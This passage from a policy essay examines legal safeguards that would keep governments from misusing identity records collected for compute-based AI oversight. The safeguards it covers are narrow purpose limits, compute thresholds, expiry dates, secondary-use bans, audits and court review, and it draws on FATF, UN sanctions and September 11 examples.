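A limit on the purposes for which a government may use computing records works only if it is specific. Allowing use for "national security" would permit almost anything. If the law allowed only "identifying developers who train models above 10²⁶ operations", the legislature would have to widen it publicly to permit other uses, though after a shock it would probably do so within weeks.

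The floor would do the most to protect ordinary customers, because a provider cannot hand over names it never collected. The statute would bar compulsory identity checks, even light ones, below a certain amount of computing power. The legislature would have to raise that amount regularly, because a fixed number would protect less as chips became cheaper, just as the Turkish limit on cash payments lost value with the lira. A serious drawback is that the floor would delay the response if developers learned to build dangerous models with much less computing power. Requiring a new act to lower it would be reasonable in most years but harmful in an emergency.

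Expiry dates are a weaker safeguard than they appear, because officials whose jobs depend on a programme will prepare the case for renewing it, while opponents have usually moved on to something else. They can also harm the public by ending a protection. The UN's humanitarian exemption for the al-Qaeda list would have lapsed after two years if the Security Council had not acted. An expiry date is more useful if the law also requires evidence by then, such as the number of dangerous projects the checks have found.

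A ban on secondary use is harder to keep when the records could save lives. In August 2001, card payments could have led the FBI to two of the September 11 hijackers. A workable ban would let a judge make exceptions for an imminent threat to life, but not for unpaid tax or pirated films. Private set intersection, which Egan and Heim mention, can help a little by letting two providers find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists.

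Independent auditors need instructions to look for excessive controls as well as gaps. FATF assessors gave Egypt the top grade for its control of charities under a standard that favoured control, and they criticised Türkiye once the standard called for proportionate rules. An auditor of identity checks on computing power could count how many customers providers had checked, how many of those checks the law required, and which agencies had asked for the results. The auditor would still need someone willing to act on its findings. Türkiye kept most of the provisions that FATF assessors criticised.

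Courts have the best record of undoing measures, as Canada's lawyers and Yassin Kadi found, but they are slow and can help only people who know a measure has affected them. A provider under a secrecy order cannot tell a customer that the state has her file. The law could end the secrecy after, say, 90 days unless a judge extends it, which would give an investigator time to act and the customer a chance to sue.
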